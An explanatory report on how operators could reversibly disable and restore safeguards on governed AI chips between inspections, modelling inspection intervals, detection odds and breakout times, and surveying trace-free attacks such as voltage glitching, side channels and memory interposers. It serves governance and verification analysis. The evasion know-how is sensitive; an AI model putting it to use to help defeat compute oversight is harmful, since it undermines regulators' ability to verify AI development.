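# Reversible Tampering with Governed AI Chips Between Inspections

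## What is a governed chip, and what does an inspector check?

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, mostly the multiplication of large matrices. NVIDIA, an American company, leads the market with its data-centre graphics processing units, or GPUs. Developers link thousands of these chips together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100s as an example of the scale at which leading developers train. Governments that want to influence the most powerful AI systems have taken an interest in the chips because they are physical objects that very few factories can make, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and therefore hard to control.

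Some proposals go beyond controlling who buys AI chips and would build a safeguard into the chip, meaning a hardware or firmware function that reports or restricts how the owner uses it. Firmware is the low-level software that a device stores permanently and runs before anything the user loads. A chip with such a safeguard is called a governed chip. The proposals usually add inspectors, who visit the data centre from time to time to check whether the safeguards are intact. However, an operator might tamper reversibly, by disabling a safeguard the day after a visit, running whatever it likes, and restoring the chip before the next visit. How useful inspections are against this depends largely on whether the tampering leaves a trace, a physical or cryptographic difference that survives the restoration.

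Most ordinary chip security protects a device's owner from outsiders. It helps less with a governed chip because the possible attacker is the owner, who has the device on the premises, along with tools and months to work on it.

### What a safeguard does

Usage logging is the simplest kind. The chip counts a proxy for computation, such as clock cycles, memory transfers or energy, and signs the total so that a regulator can rely on it. The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. Regulators could check those figures against the chip's signed total.

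Licensing uses the meter to limit how much work the chip can do. The chip accepts a signed digital licence for a certain amount of work, then slows down or stops when that amount is used up, until the operator obtains another licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe how to prevent the obvious frauds. The provider's signature prevents the operator from forging licences, a rising serial number prevents the same licence from being used twice, and a device number ties each licence to one chip.

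Location reporting relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed answer. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be. An operator who delays the answer only makes the chip look further away, which a regulator can treat as suspicious.

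### Where the safeguard sits

These functions share a few parts. Firmware does the counting and checks licences. A security processor, a small circuit separate from the main one, checks that the firmware is genuine and holds the signing keys, the secret numbers the chip uses to sign its reports. A protective enclosure may surround the chip, the server or the whole rack. An attacker can try to replace the firmware, falsify the meter, read out the keys or open the enclosure.

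All the other parts depend on the root of trust, usually a key that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon together with a little code that nobody can change afterwards. The root of trust makes attestation possible, in which the chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware, a short number that changes if anyone alters the firmware, and signs it with its private key. A remote party checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the fingerprint with the one the manufacturer published. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes this arrangement in the network switches of its GB200 systems, where only the component itself can access its private key and a chain of certificates links that key to NVIDIA. Attestation has two limits. A valid signature proves only that something holding the key produced it, so a copied key defeats the check. The fingerprint also describes the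 firmware only at the moment of measurement, so it doesn't show what the chip ran earlier.

### Tamper-evident, tamper-responsive, tamper-proof

A tamper-evident device is one on which interference leaves a trace that an inspector can find. The lid of a jam jar is a plain example: its button pops up when someone breaks the vacuum. (A patient cook can reheat the jar and draw the button down again, which is reversible tampering in miniature.)

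A tamper-responsive device reacts when it detects tampering. For example, some hardware security modules, the boxes in which banks and other firms keep cryptographic keys, erase the keys when someone opens the case. The drawback is false alarms. If each chip in a cluster of 10,000 had one false alarm every ten years, the operator would lose nearly three chips a day.

O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if it makes tampering impossible within the abilities and budget of any relevant attacker, so whether a measure qualifies depends on who might attack it. A bank vault is tamper-proof against burglars with crowbars, but not against burglars with cutting equipment and a few days to work. For accelerators, they can offer only candidates, such as an enclosure with a fine electrical mesh that detects any breach and triggers a response.

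Inspections rely on tamper-evidence. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends tamper-evidence as a relatively feasible next step and suggests that it could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Full tamper-proofing would come later and make inspections less necessary. But the recommendation depends on CNAS's assumption that tampering would leave "indelible" evidence. If an operator can remove the evidence, occasional inspections lose much of their value.

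### An inspection, step by step

Ansari counts on-site inspection among the few verification methods that governments could use today, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. International agreements on AI chips are still only ideas or in early negotiation, so no settled inspection procedure exists, and any outline of a visit has to rely on what the proposals have in common. Before the visit, the operator would declare its chip inventory, ideally one that the inspector can compare with a registry that tracks each chip from factory to scrapping.

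1. **Draw a sample.** The inspector, not the operator, picks chips at random from the declared inventory, because examining every chip in a large data centre would take too long.
2. **Confirm identity.** The inspector compares the serial number with the registry, then sends the chip a fresh random number to sign. A fresh number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer.
3. **Examine the enclosure.** This means looking for broken seals, altered housings, and signs that someone has taken components off a board and put them back. A strict regime might also take a few chips away for destructive examination in a laboratory.
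4. **Read the records.** The inspector collects usage totals, licences and logs and compares them with the work the operator has declared. In a scheme that Ansari attributes to the researcher Yonadav Shavit, chips would also save occasional snapshots of the model in training, and inspectors would check the logs of the sampled chips against them.

The inspector's chance of catching the operator depends heavily on steps two to four. Let *f* be the fraction of chips that the operator has altered, *s* the number of chips in the sample, and *p* the chance that the inspector recognises an altered chip when examining it. The chance of catching the operator is then roughly 1 − (1 − *fp*)ˢ. Suppose the operator has altered 100 chips out of 10,000 and the inspector samples 300. If the inspector recognises every altered chip in the sample, the chance is about 95 per cent. If the inspector recognises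 only one in ten, it falls to 26 per cent. If the operator restores the altered chips perfectly, *p* is zero and the inspector has no chance of catching the operator, however large the sample.

### What the operator wants

Reversible tampering best suits an operator who wants to use the chip without limits. The operator needs to disable the safeguard only while the illicit computation runs, and can restore the chip afterwards. Where the safeguard limits how many accelerators may work together, O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised devices could connect clusters that are supposed to be separate. If 5 altered chips out of 10,000 were enough, an inspector who could recognise an altered chip at a glance would still have only a 14 per cent chance of finding one in a random sample of 300.

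An operator needs to steal a chip's key only once, and still has a copy of it after restoring the chip. The operator can use the copy to sign false reports, or load it into another device that answers location challenges in the original chip's place. The inspector then has to find traces of a single break-in, possibly years old, on a chip that works normally.

The operator may also want to remove the chip from the site. The operator can then leave the safeguard untouched, but needs to have something in the rack on the day of the visit. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) mentions a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and shipped them to China after the inspection. The chips were genuine and, as far as the account goes, nobody had tampered with them.

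### Who the operator is

Ansari sorts attackers by their means. Commercial firms want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties, and they mostly use logical attacks, such as modifying firmware or disguising one kind of workload as another. Signed firmware and a sound root of trust can in principle stop these attacks. Ansari ranks well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions above commercial firms, a group that would include organised smugglers and other criminals. They can attack hardware physically, for example by measuring a chip's power draw to recover a secret, but would do so selectively. States have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits.

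Ansari argues that even a state could not plausibly do this to thousands of chips one at a time. That is somewhat reassuring if the operator must alter every chip, but much less so if a few bridges or one stolen key would be enough. Ansari thinks the more serious threat from states is a compromised supply chain, in which someone inserts a backdoor during design or manufacturing. Every chip in the batch would carry the backdoor, so the operator would not need to restore any of them.

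CNAS distinguishes settings by the attacker's means and by how much the attacker minds being caught. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they no longer care whether they are discovered. Reversible tampering belongs mainly to the covert setting, because a state that has decided to break an agreement in public has no reason to undo its changes to the chips.

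### What exists today

Chips already on sale have many of the features a governed chip needs. The H100 has keys that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at manufacture, a secure boot process that accepts only signed firmware, and attestation. Intel runs a separate service that can check attestations from the H100 and the newer B200, singly or in groups. These products lack protection designed against a hostile owner. Ansari cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that the H100's features, built for customers sharing a cloud, "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

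| Safeguard | In products by late 2026 | Still proposed or in development |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and attestation | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | Versions that withstand an owner with a laboratory |
| Usage logging | Performance counters on the H100, made for debugging | Meters that resist tampering |
| Licensing | Intel On Demand, which unlocks certain chip functions for a fee | Licences that run out as an accelerator works |
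| Location reporting | NVIDIA software that customers install | Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Tamper-responsive housing | Hardware security modules | Enclosures for accelerators, which give off far more heat |

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to 4 years. The 18 months would have ended in mid-2025, and in April 2026 Ansari still classified on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as needing research and development.

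Location and integrity checks have moved faster. In late 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays to NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA presented the wider service as optional and said its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Converge Digest (2026) reported that the service, Fleet Intelligence, was generally available by May 2026. A software agent on the customer's server collects signed measurements from each GPU, and an NVIDIA service compares them with reference values, daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence monitors the health of three generations of chips but checks the integrity of only the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so operators with H100s get no integrity check.

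On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence service compulsory for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. NVIDIA said the service covered over 100,000 GPUs, about as many as a single leading training cluster can contain. The company also says it will keep sending people to customer sites after delivery to confirm that the products are still where they are allowed to be. These visits are the closest thing to an inspection in the announcement. Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which was not yet law when Eastland described its progress in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, a few days after NVIDIA's announcement.

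## What does the inspection interval limit if tampering can be undone?

The inspection interval limits how long someone can misuse the chips undetected only if the misuse is still visible when inspectors arrive. If it is, inspections every 90 days would prevent misuse from going undetected for longer than that.

### A model with three times

The inspection interval, *T*, is the time between successive inspections. The disabling time, *a*, is how long the operator needs to disable the safeguards on all the chips it wants to misuse. The restoration time, *r*, is how long it needs to return those chips to a state that passes inspection. In this model, the operator starts tampering as soon as the inspectors leave. It also knows the date of the next visit, an assumption that random or unannounced visits would weaken. Because the inspectors choose which chips to examine, the operator has to restore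 every chip it has misused, unless it can show them other chips instead.

Suppose tampering leaves a lasting trace that inspectors always find. Restoring the chips would then be pointless, so the operator disables the safeguards and runs the chips until the inspectors arrive. The misused chips can all run together for at most *T* − *a*. The operator can do this only once, provided someone acts on the inspectors' findings.

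If tampering leaves no trace, the operator can stop early enough to restore the chips and pass the inspection. Stopping early makes each episode slightly shorter, but the operator can still misuse all the chips for up to *T* − *a* − *r* in every interval. The inspection interval therefore limits the length of each episode and the share of time that the operator can misuse the chips, which is at most (*T* − *a* − *r*)/*T*, but it does not limit the total misuse over all intervals.

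Suppose a data centre holds 10,000 governed chips and the operator wants to misuse 2,000 of them. Inspectors come every 90 days, and the operator needs five days to disable the chips and five days to restore them. If the tampering leaves a lasting trace, the operator can misuse the chips for 85 days, but only once. If it leaves no trace, the operator can misuse them for 80 days in every interval, or about 320 days in a year and 1,600 in five years.

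If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 2,000 chips perform about 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 80 days, a little over half of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gave roughly the same figure for training that year's most powerful models. An operator whose tampering leaves a lasting trace gets 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations from its 85 days, and the inspectors discover the tampering before the total reaches 10²⁵. If the tampering leaves no trace, the operator passes 10²⁵ during the second interval.

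### Stopping and resuming

Limiting the length of each episode is less useful because a training run doesn't have to finish in one go. Training software routinely saves the model's state to storage so that a hardware fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. An operator can use the same files to stop before an inspection and resume afterwards.

Suppose the operator in the example wants to train a model that needs 160 days on its 2,000 chips. Without inspections, it would spend five days disabling the safeguards and finish on day 165. With an inspection on day 90, it stops on day 85, restores the chips, passes, disables the safeguards again and finishes on day 175, ten days later than it would have without the inspection. An inspector who examined only the chips would have no reason to find the saved files, and the operator could also encrypt them or keep them elsewhere.

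The interruption matters more for work that can't wait. An operator that wants to run a finished model around the clock has to do without the misused chips for ten days in every 90. The interruption also matters more to a state that believes it is in a close race and would suffer from even a short delay. For training, the break is generally a nuisance that a patient operator can plan around.

### How short would the interval have to be?

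If *T* ≤ *a* + *r*, the operator cannot run all its chips at once, because it would have to start restoring the first chips by the time it had disabled the last ones. In the example, inspections at least every ten days would prevent this.

Even then the operator can stagger the work, running each chip from when its safeguard is disabled until its turn for restoration. On average, a chip starts halfway through the disabling period and stops halfway through the restoration period, so it runs for *T* − (*a* + *r*)/2. With inspections every ten days, the average chip runs for five days. Two thousand chips then provide 10,000 chip-days of illicit compute (computation done while the safeguard is disabled) in an interval that was supposed to provide none.

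If the interval is shorter than *a* + *r*, the operator gets the most illicit compute by tampering with fewer chips. Its technicians spend the first part of the interval disabling safeguards and the rest restoring them. If they could disable *m* chips in time *a* and restore them in time *r*, they can process *mT*/(*a* + *r*) chips per interval, and these chips provide *mT*²/(2(*a* + *r*)) chip-days. The table shows how much illicit compute the operator in the example could get in 90 days, out of the 180,000 chip-days that 2,000 chips would provide if they ran continuously.

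| Inspection interval | Chip-days in 90 days, all 2,000 chips running together | Chip-days in 90 days, staggered |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 160,000 | 170,000 |
| 30 days | 120,000 | 150,000 |
| 15 days | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| 10 days | 0 | 90,000 |
| 5 days | 0 | 45,000 |
| 1 day | 0 | 9,000 |

Inspecting every ten days instead of every 90 means nine times as many visits but removes only about half of the staggered compute. The staggered figures somewhat overstate the compute an operator could use to train a single large model, because the number of working chips changes from day to day and training works best on a steady number. They are more accurate for work that splits into many separate jobs.

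Very short intervals would also require many inspectors. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities, carried out 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Visiting just 40 data centres every five days would take about as many inspections. Baker estimated that the world then had between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, though fewer with the most advanced AI chips.

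### Labour sets the restoration time

The example assumes five days for restoration, which is fairly demanding if people have to work on the hardware by hand. If each chip takes two technician-hours to restore, 2,000 chips take 4,000 hours. Twenty people working eight hours a day would need 25 days, so the operator would need 100 people to finish in five.

If disabling the safeguards took the crew of 20 another 25 days, a 90-day interval would leave only 40 days in which all the chips could run together, and a 50-day interval would leave none. Chip designers can therefore help inspectors by making the chips slower to restore, even if they can't make tampering leave a trace. Each additional hour of work per chip adds 12.5 days to the restoration time for a crew of 20.

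The operator can respond by hiring more people, but each of them is a possible witness. Baker counts inspections, video surveillance and human sources as three layers of defence against tampering. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of agreement. Because a determined state could prevent its employees from contacting an inspector, Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person conversations with staff. A crew of 100 repeating the same secret job every three months would be hard to keep quiet, though no source has measured how hard.

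Labour is a much weaker limit in two cases. First, if the operator can disable the safeguard through firmware, it can alter thousands of chips at once over the network, and *a* and *r* may shrink to hours or less. Inspectors would then have to come several times a day to prevent full use of the chips. Second, a few altered chips could bridge separate clusters, as O'Gara and colleagues warn. If five were enough, two technicians could restore them in an afternoon.

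A regulator cannot choose a safe inspection interval without knowing which attacks the chips resist. A 50-day interval could be short enough against an operator with soldering irons and 20 technicians, but almost useless against one with a working firmware attack.

### Traces that inspectors sometimes miss

Many traces will fall between the two extremes. A tampered chip might carry a faint mark that an inspector notices only some of the time. The earlier sampling formula covers such cases, with *q* here for the inspector's chance of recognising a tampered chip (there called *p*). In the example, the operator has tampered with a fifth of the chips. If the inspector examines 50, the chance of detection per inspection is about

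1 − (1 − 0.2*q*)⁵⁰.

| Chance of spotting a trace (*q*) | Detection per inspection, 50 chips | Average number of inspections until discovery | Sample needed for 90 per cent detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 1.0 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 64% | 1.6 | 114 |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 10.5 | about 1,150 |

An inspector who misses half of the traces catches the operator at almost every inspection, because the sample contains about ten tampered chips. If the inspector misses 99 out of 100 traces, catching the operator takes more than ten inspections on average. At one inspection every 90 days, that is over two and a half years, during which the operator gets about 840 days of illicit compute, or 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

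When *q* is above zero, the inspection interval again limits the total, at least on average. The expected amount of illicit compute is the length of one episode divided by the chance of detection per inspection. With *q* at 0.01, inspecting every 45 days would reduce the expected total from 840 days to about 370. Keeping the 90-day interval and doubling the sample to 100 chips would reduce it to about 440. Ignoring travel costs, an inspectorate limited to a fixed number of chips a year therefore does slightly better with frequent small samples than with rare large ones.

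Finding better ways to recognise tampering helps more than either. If *q* rose from 0.01 to 0.1, the expected total would fall to about 126 days with no change to the interval or the sample. Nuclear inspectors have debated a similar choice for decades. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) described wide disagreement about whether to put more effort into detecting violations sooner or more reliably.

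Some operators would try to avoid detection by misusing fewer chips. If an operator tampers with only 100 of its 10,000 chips and *q* is 0.5, the chance of detection per inspection falls from 99.5 per cent to 22 per cent. But 100 chips need about eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations, and the operator would have to pass some 32 inspections in that time. Its chance of passing them all is about 1 in 3,000, though it would be about 85 per cent if *q* were 0.01. Small-scale misuse is therefore a good strategy only when inspectors can recognise few of the traces.

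These averages assume that each inspection has an independent chance of finding a trace of tampering. If an inspector misses a trace because no existing instrument can detect it, the next inspector will miss it too, and the operator can keep tampering until inspection methods improve. A detection probability of 0.01 is then misleading, because the real probability is zero until that improvement and perhaps close to one afterwards.

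Inspectors are more likely to discover tampering if its traces accumulate. Suppose restoration is perfect on 99 per cent of the chips but leaves an obvious, permanent mark on the other 1 per cent. In the first interval, the chance of detection is the same 9.5 per cent as before. If each round of tampering marks another 20 chips, the average number of inspections until discovery falls from over ten to about four. The operator can try to find and withdraw the marked chips before the visit, but then it has to explain where they went.

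Published estimates of how many chips inspectors would need to examine have mostly left *q* out. Baker gives the number of examinations a year as

*F* · log(1 − *p*)/log(1 − *M*/*N*),

where *F* is the number of rounds of inspection a year, *p* is the desired chance of detection (a different *p* from the one in the earlier sampling formula), *M* is the number of chips that a serious violation needs, and *N* is the number of chips in the world. With 2.5 billion chips in total and a violation that needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detection. The formula assumes that an inspector who picks a tampered chip always recognises it. To allow for missed traces, one can replace *M*/*N* with *qM*/*N*. With *q* at 0.01, the number of examinations rises about a hundredfold, to between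 5.8 million and 58 million.

Examining more chips takes more computing capacity out of use. Baker supposes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day, and finds that annual inspections would take up about 0.006 per cent of computing capacity if a violation needed 10,000 chips. At *q* = 0.01, annual inspections would take up 0.6 per cent, and monthly inspections about 7.6 per cent. Baker stresses that the original figures are very rough. They still support the claim that inspections would take up little computing capacity, but only for tampering that inspectors can usually recognise.

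### What nuclear inspectors can assume

The idea of matching an inspection interval to a threat comes largely from nuclear inspections, which the IAEA calls "safeguards" (a different sense from the safeguard on a chip). The agency bases how often it inspects on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, 1 to 3 months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further.

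The IAEA based its goals for timely detection on these estimates, according to the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary. Inspectors should detect a diversion within a month if the material could go directly into a weapon, within three months if it first had to be separated from used fuel, and within a year if it needed further enrichment or time in a reactor. The agency allowed longer times in states where it had concluded there were no undeclared nuclear materials or activities.

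Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, points out that a month is about three times as long as it takes to make weapon parts from metal. A state could therefore finish its parts before the inspectors arrived, even if they came on time. Cochran considers the estimate of 7 to 10 days for this work realistic, because Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. He also says that inspections were less frequent in practice than the goals required, because the IAEA had limited resources and member countries resisted.

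However, such an inspection would still find a shortfall. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb, and if a state removes that much from a store, it is still missing at the next count. The inspectors may be too late to prevent the weapon, but they can raise the alarm, and the shortfall would grow if the state repeated the removal every month. This helps explain why, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2017), the IAEA judges its own work more by whether it has accounted for the material over the whole period, usually a year, than by whether each interim inspection took place on time.

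After 80 days of illicit training, the same 2,000 chips are still in the same racks, so there is no shortfall of this kind. An operator that restores its chips before an inspection keeps the trained model, which it can copy and store anywhere, whereas a state that returned its diverted plutonium would give up the material for its bomb.

Nuclear inspectors do face operators who try to hide missing material. The IAEA's list of known concealment methods includes borrowing material from another facility during an inspection, using dummy fuel, and tampering with the agency's equipment. A short inspection interval alone would not be enough against these methods for nuclear material either. The agency also uses seals and cameras to monitor material when no inspector is present, and it can inspect several facilities at once so that it doesn't count the same material twice.

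A closer parallel to reversible tampering is the misuse of a uranium enrichment plant between visits. Cochran quotes the analyst Marvin Miller on plants permitted to produce only low-enriched uranium and inspected about once a month. An operator could understate the plant's capacity, feed in undeclared uranium after the inspectors left, and produce more low-enriched uranium than it declared. At the time, the IAEA had no procedure to detect this. If the operator used the plant to produce highly enriched uranium, tiny particles would almost inevitably escape and settle on surfaces. From 1995, inspectors wiped those surfaces and analysed the particles, and Miller says confidence in detecting this kind of misuse improved dramatically.

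The interval was the same for both kinds of misuse, but inspectors became more likely to detect one of them because they had found a trace that outlasted the activity and that the operator could not easily remove. The IAEA's way of setting intervals makes sense for governed chips only if a similar trace exists, so that an inspector who comes on day 90 can tell what happened on day 40.

### How long would it take to compute something dangerous?

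For AI, the equivalent of conversion time is the compute breakout time, which runs from the start of tampering until the operator finishes the computation that the agreement is meant to prevent. If disabling the safeguards takes time *a*, the computation needs *C* operations, and each of the *m* misused chips performs *s* useful operations a second, the breakout time is *a* + *C*/(*ms*). For 10²⁵ operations on the 2,000 chips in the example, it is about 150 days, including five days to disable the safeguards.

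If tampering leaves a trace that inspectors always find, inspections less than 150 days apart will catch this operator before it finishes. Wasil and colleagues similarly say that verification should detect a violation before a country gains any meaningful advantage. If tampering leaves no trace, the regulator learns very little from comparing the interval with the breakout time. With inspections every 90 days, the operator reaches 10²⁵ operations on about day 160, ten days later than it would have without inspections.

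Breakout times also shrink quickly as the number of chips grows. A site with 5,000 chips needs 58 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, while a cluster of 100,000 chips, which is within the range that leading developers use, needs less than three days. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a modest site that could combine with others in a distributed training run, so inspectors can't assess each site separately.

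For such a large cluster, inspections at any practical interval would not catch a firmware attack in time, even if the attack left an obvious trace. Physical tampering is less worrying at this scale. If disabling a safeguard took two technician-hours per chip, 100 technicians would need 250 days for 100,000 chips, and inspectors could find the early part of that work. More efficient training methods may also reduce the amount of computing that a dangerous model requires, which would shorten the breakout time on any given set of chips.

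Scher and Thiergart describe an approach that suits reversible tampering better than a fixed interval. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check the entries, and the data centre shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10²⁵ operations take about 6.9 million chip-hours. The 10,000 chips in the example provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so inspectors would have to verify at least 68 per cent of those hours to rule out a violation within that interval.

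But unverified hours add up from one interval to the next, because the operator can save its work. Over a year, the same chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours, and inspectors would have to account for 92 per cent of them. Over five years, that share rises to more than 98 per cent. Checking the chips' condition on four days a year helps inspectors do this only if the checks reveal something about the days in between.

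## Which attacks leave no physical trace?

An inspector's chance of recognising a tampered chip depends largely on what the operator did to the hardware. Some attacks only disturb a running chip from outside or take measurements from it, and these usually leave the silicon unchanged. But the operator often has to prepare the machine first, for example by lifting off a heatsink or soldering wires to a circuit board, and that work can leave marks.

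### How far into the chip the attacker goes

A chip is a small piece of silicon, the die, inside a protective package. A thin coating, the passivation layer, covers the die's surface. Researchers commonly sort physical attacks by how many of these layers the attacker goes through. In *Semi-Invasive Attacks*, a short definition from 2001, Skorobogatov added a middle class to the existing two.

In a non-invasive attack, the attacker leaves the package closed and interferes with the chip's power supply or clock signal, or measures how much current the chip draws. Skorobogatov considered these attacks particularly dangerous because a device's owner might not notice the theft of a key, and because attackers can copy the equipment cheaply and use it on many devices. With a governed chip, the inspector might not notice the attack. According to *Provable Security against Physical Attacks* (2010),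 a set of workshop slides, non-invasive attacks "normally do not leave tamper evidence".

An invasive attack goes through the chip's passivation layer to probe its internal wiring or change the circuit. Skorobogatov says this takes hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory and destroys the package. *Hardware Security Evaluation of MAX 10 FPGA* (2019) says that invasive attacks "always leave traces and often destroy the chip". A focused ion beam, which can cut microscopic connections and make new ones, could in principle disable a safeguard permanently. To restore the chip, the operator would have to reverse the edit and find a way to replace the package.

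In a semi-invasive attack, Skorobogatov's middle class, the attacker opens the package but leaves the passivation layer intact, then works on the exposed die with lasers, ultraviolet light or other radiation. *Hardware Security of Semiconductor Chips* (2011) describes such attacks as less damaging than invasive ones and easier to repeat. The chip can keep working afterwards, but an inspector who lifts the heatsink may see that someone has opened the package. This evidence is weaker on a chip whose heatsink sits directly on the silicon, because the attacker may not have needed to open anything.

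An operator can also learn how to attack its chips by studying one that no inspector will examine. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) worked out how AMD encrypts the firmware of one generation of server processors by studying a processor from the previous generation. They didn't need to open either chip, but an operator with a laboratory could take a few chips apart, report them as broken, and use what it learned to attack the others from outside. The inspector would find a few chips missing from the inventory and no damage on the rest.

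These classes describe what an attack does to the chip, but an inspector examines the whole server. *Provable Security against Physical Attacks* lists a soldering station among the tools for non-invasive attacks, so an attack can count as non-invasive and still leave fresh solder on the circuit board.

### Faults that disappear

Digital circuits work reliably only within certain limits of voltage, temperature and timing. In a fault injection attack, an attacker briefly pushes the chip outside those limits to make it commit an error, such as misreading a number or skipping an instruction. If the chip skips the instruction that rejects unsigned firmware, it runs the attacker's firmware.

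*Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) lists voltage glitches, clock glitches, electromagnetic interference and lasers as ways to cause the disturbance. A voltage glitch briefly changes the supply voltage, and a clock glitch upsets the regular pulse that keeps the circuits in step. An electromagnetic pulse induces unwanted voltages from a short distance away. A laser can target a much smaller part of the circuit but has to reach the silicon, so the chip's package usually has to be opened.

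*Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) reports that the effects of non-invasive faults usually disappear once a reasonably careful attacker removes the stimulus or resets the device. Based on work on phones, it rates the risk of damage as low for voltage and electromagnetic glitches and moderate for clock glitches.

Buhren and Krachenfels give the most detailed example from a server, an attack on the AMD Secure Processor, which is the root of trust in AMD's server chips. They briefly lowered its voltage while the machine started, which made the processor accept firmware signed with their own key. The attack used about $42 of equipment and worked on all three generations of AMD server processors that then supported encrypted virtual machines.

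The attackers needed physical access to the server. They soldered two wires to the motherboard and replaced the firmware on a separate memory chip. Preparing a machine with the newest of the three processors took them under four hours. The attack then ran automatically, making an attempt about every three seconds. Fewer than one attempt in 500 succeeded, but the average wait for a success was only 13.5 to 46.5 minutes, depending on the processor.

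The voltage drops don't seem to have worn the hardware out. The researchers made 486,695 attempts on the newest model, equivalent to almost 18 days of nonstop testing, and 170 succeeded. A laboratory might still find subtler signs of ageing, but an inspector on a site visit probably wouldn't.

Remote checks would not have found the tampering either. The altered firmware could run while the machine's attestation reports remained valid, and the same access let the researchers extract the keys that sign those reports. An inspector who opened the server during the attack could have seen the wires and the small control board. After the operator removed them and restored the original firmware, the remaining evidence would be traces of soldering on the motherboard.

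Attackers can sometimes cause faults, or steal the same secrets, without touching the machine. Buhren and Krachenfels describe earlier attacks on Intel processors in which software changed the supply voltage through a built-in control. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protections, cites a 2026 paper in which researchers used only software to extract a root secret from the newest of the three processor generations. Such an attack leaves no wires to remove and no solder for an inspector to find.

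### Attacks that only listen

In a side-channel attack, the attacker works out a secret from physical effects of a computation. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) gives power use and timing variations as examples. A processor draws slightly different amounts of current for different instructions and data, so someone who measures the current while the chip uses a key may be able to reconstruct the key.

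A side-channel attack doesn't change the chip, so afterwards the operator only has to restore whatever they moved to get a sensor close enough. Such attacks suit an operator who wants to copy a signing key once. They are less useful for stopping a usage meter, because learning a secret doesn't by itself prevent the meter from counting.

The closest parallels to a governed chip come from confidential computing, in which a server's processor encrypts a customer's data in memory so that even the server's owner can't read it. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. According to Intel, the first two differed in that WireTap's interposer passively read the encrypted data, while Battering RAM's actively redirected memory accesses. Both required direct access to the hardware.

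The Battering RAM attack uses an interposer that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with colleagues in Birmingham. It worked on Intel and AMD servers and required only limited access to the motherboard. The researchers wrote on their website, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, that the device behaved normally while the server started, passed all trust checks, and became malicious later, when a switch was flipped. An operator could leave such a device in place for weeks without a start-up check finding it.

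The university also says that someone with physical access could carry out the attack "without leaving any trace". It makes this claim in a press release that doesn't describe any examination of a server after an attack. An inspector who opened the server while the interposer was inside could see it. Once the interposer is out, however, it is hard to think of a mark that would distinguish the attack from an ordinary change of memory modules.

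In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the passive approach to servers with DDR5, a newer type of memory. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date and trusted, and needed to observe only one signing operation to get a key.

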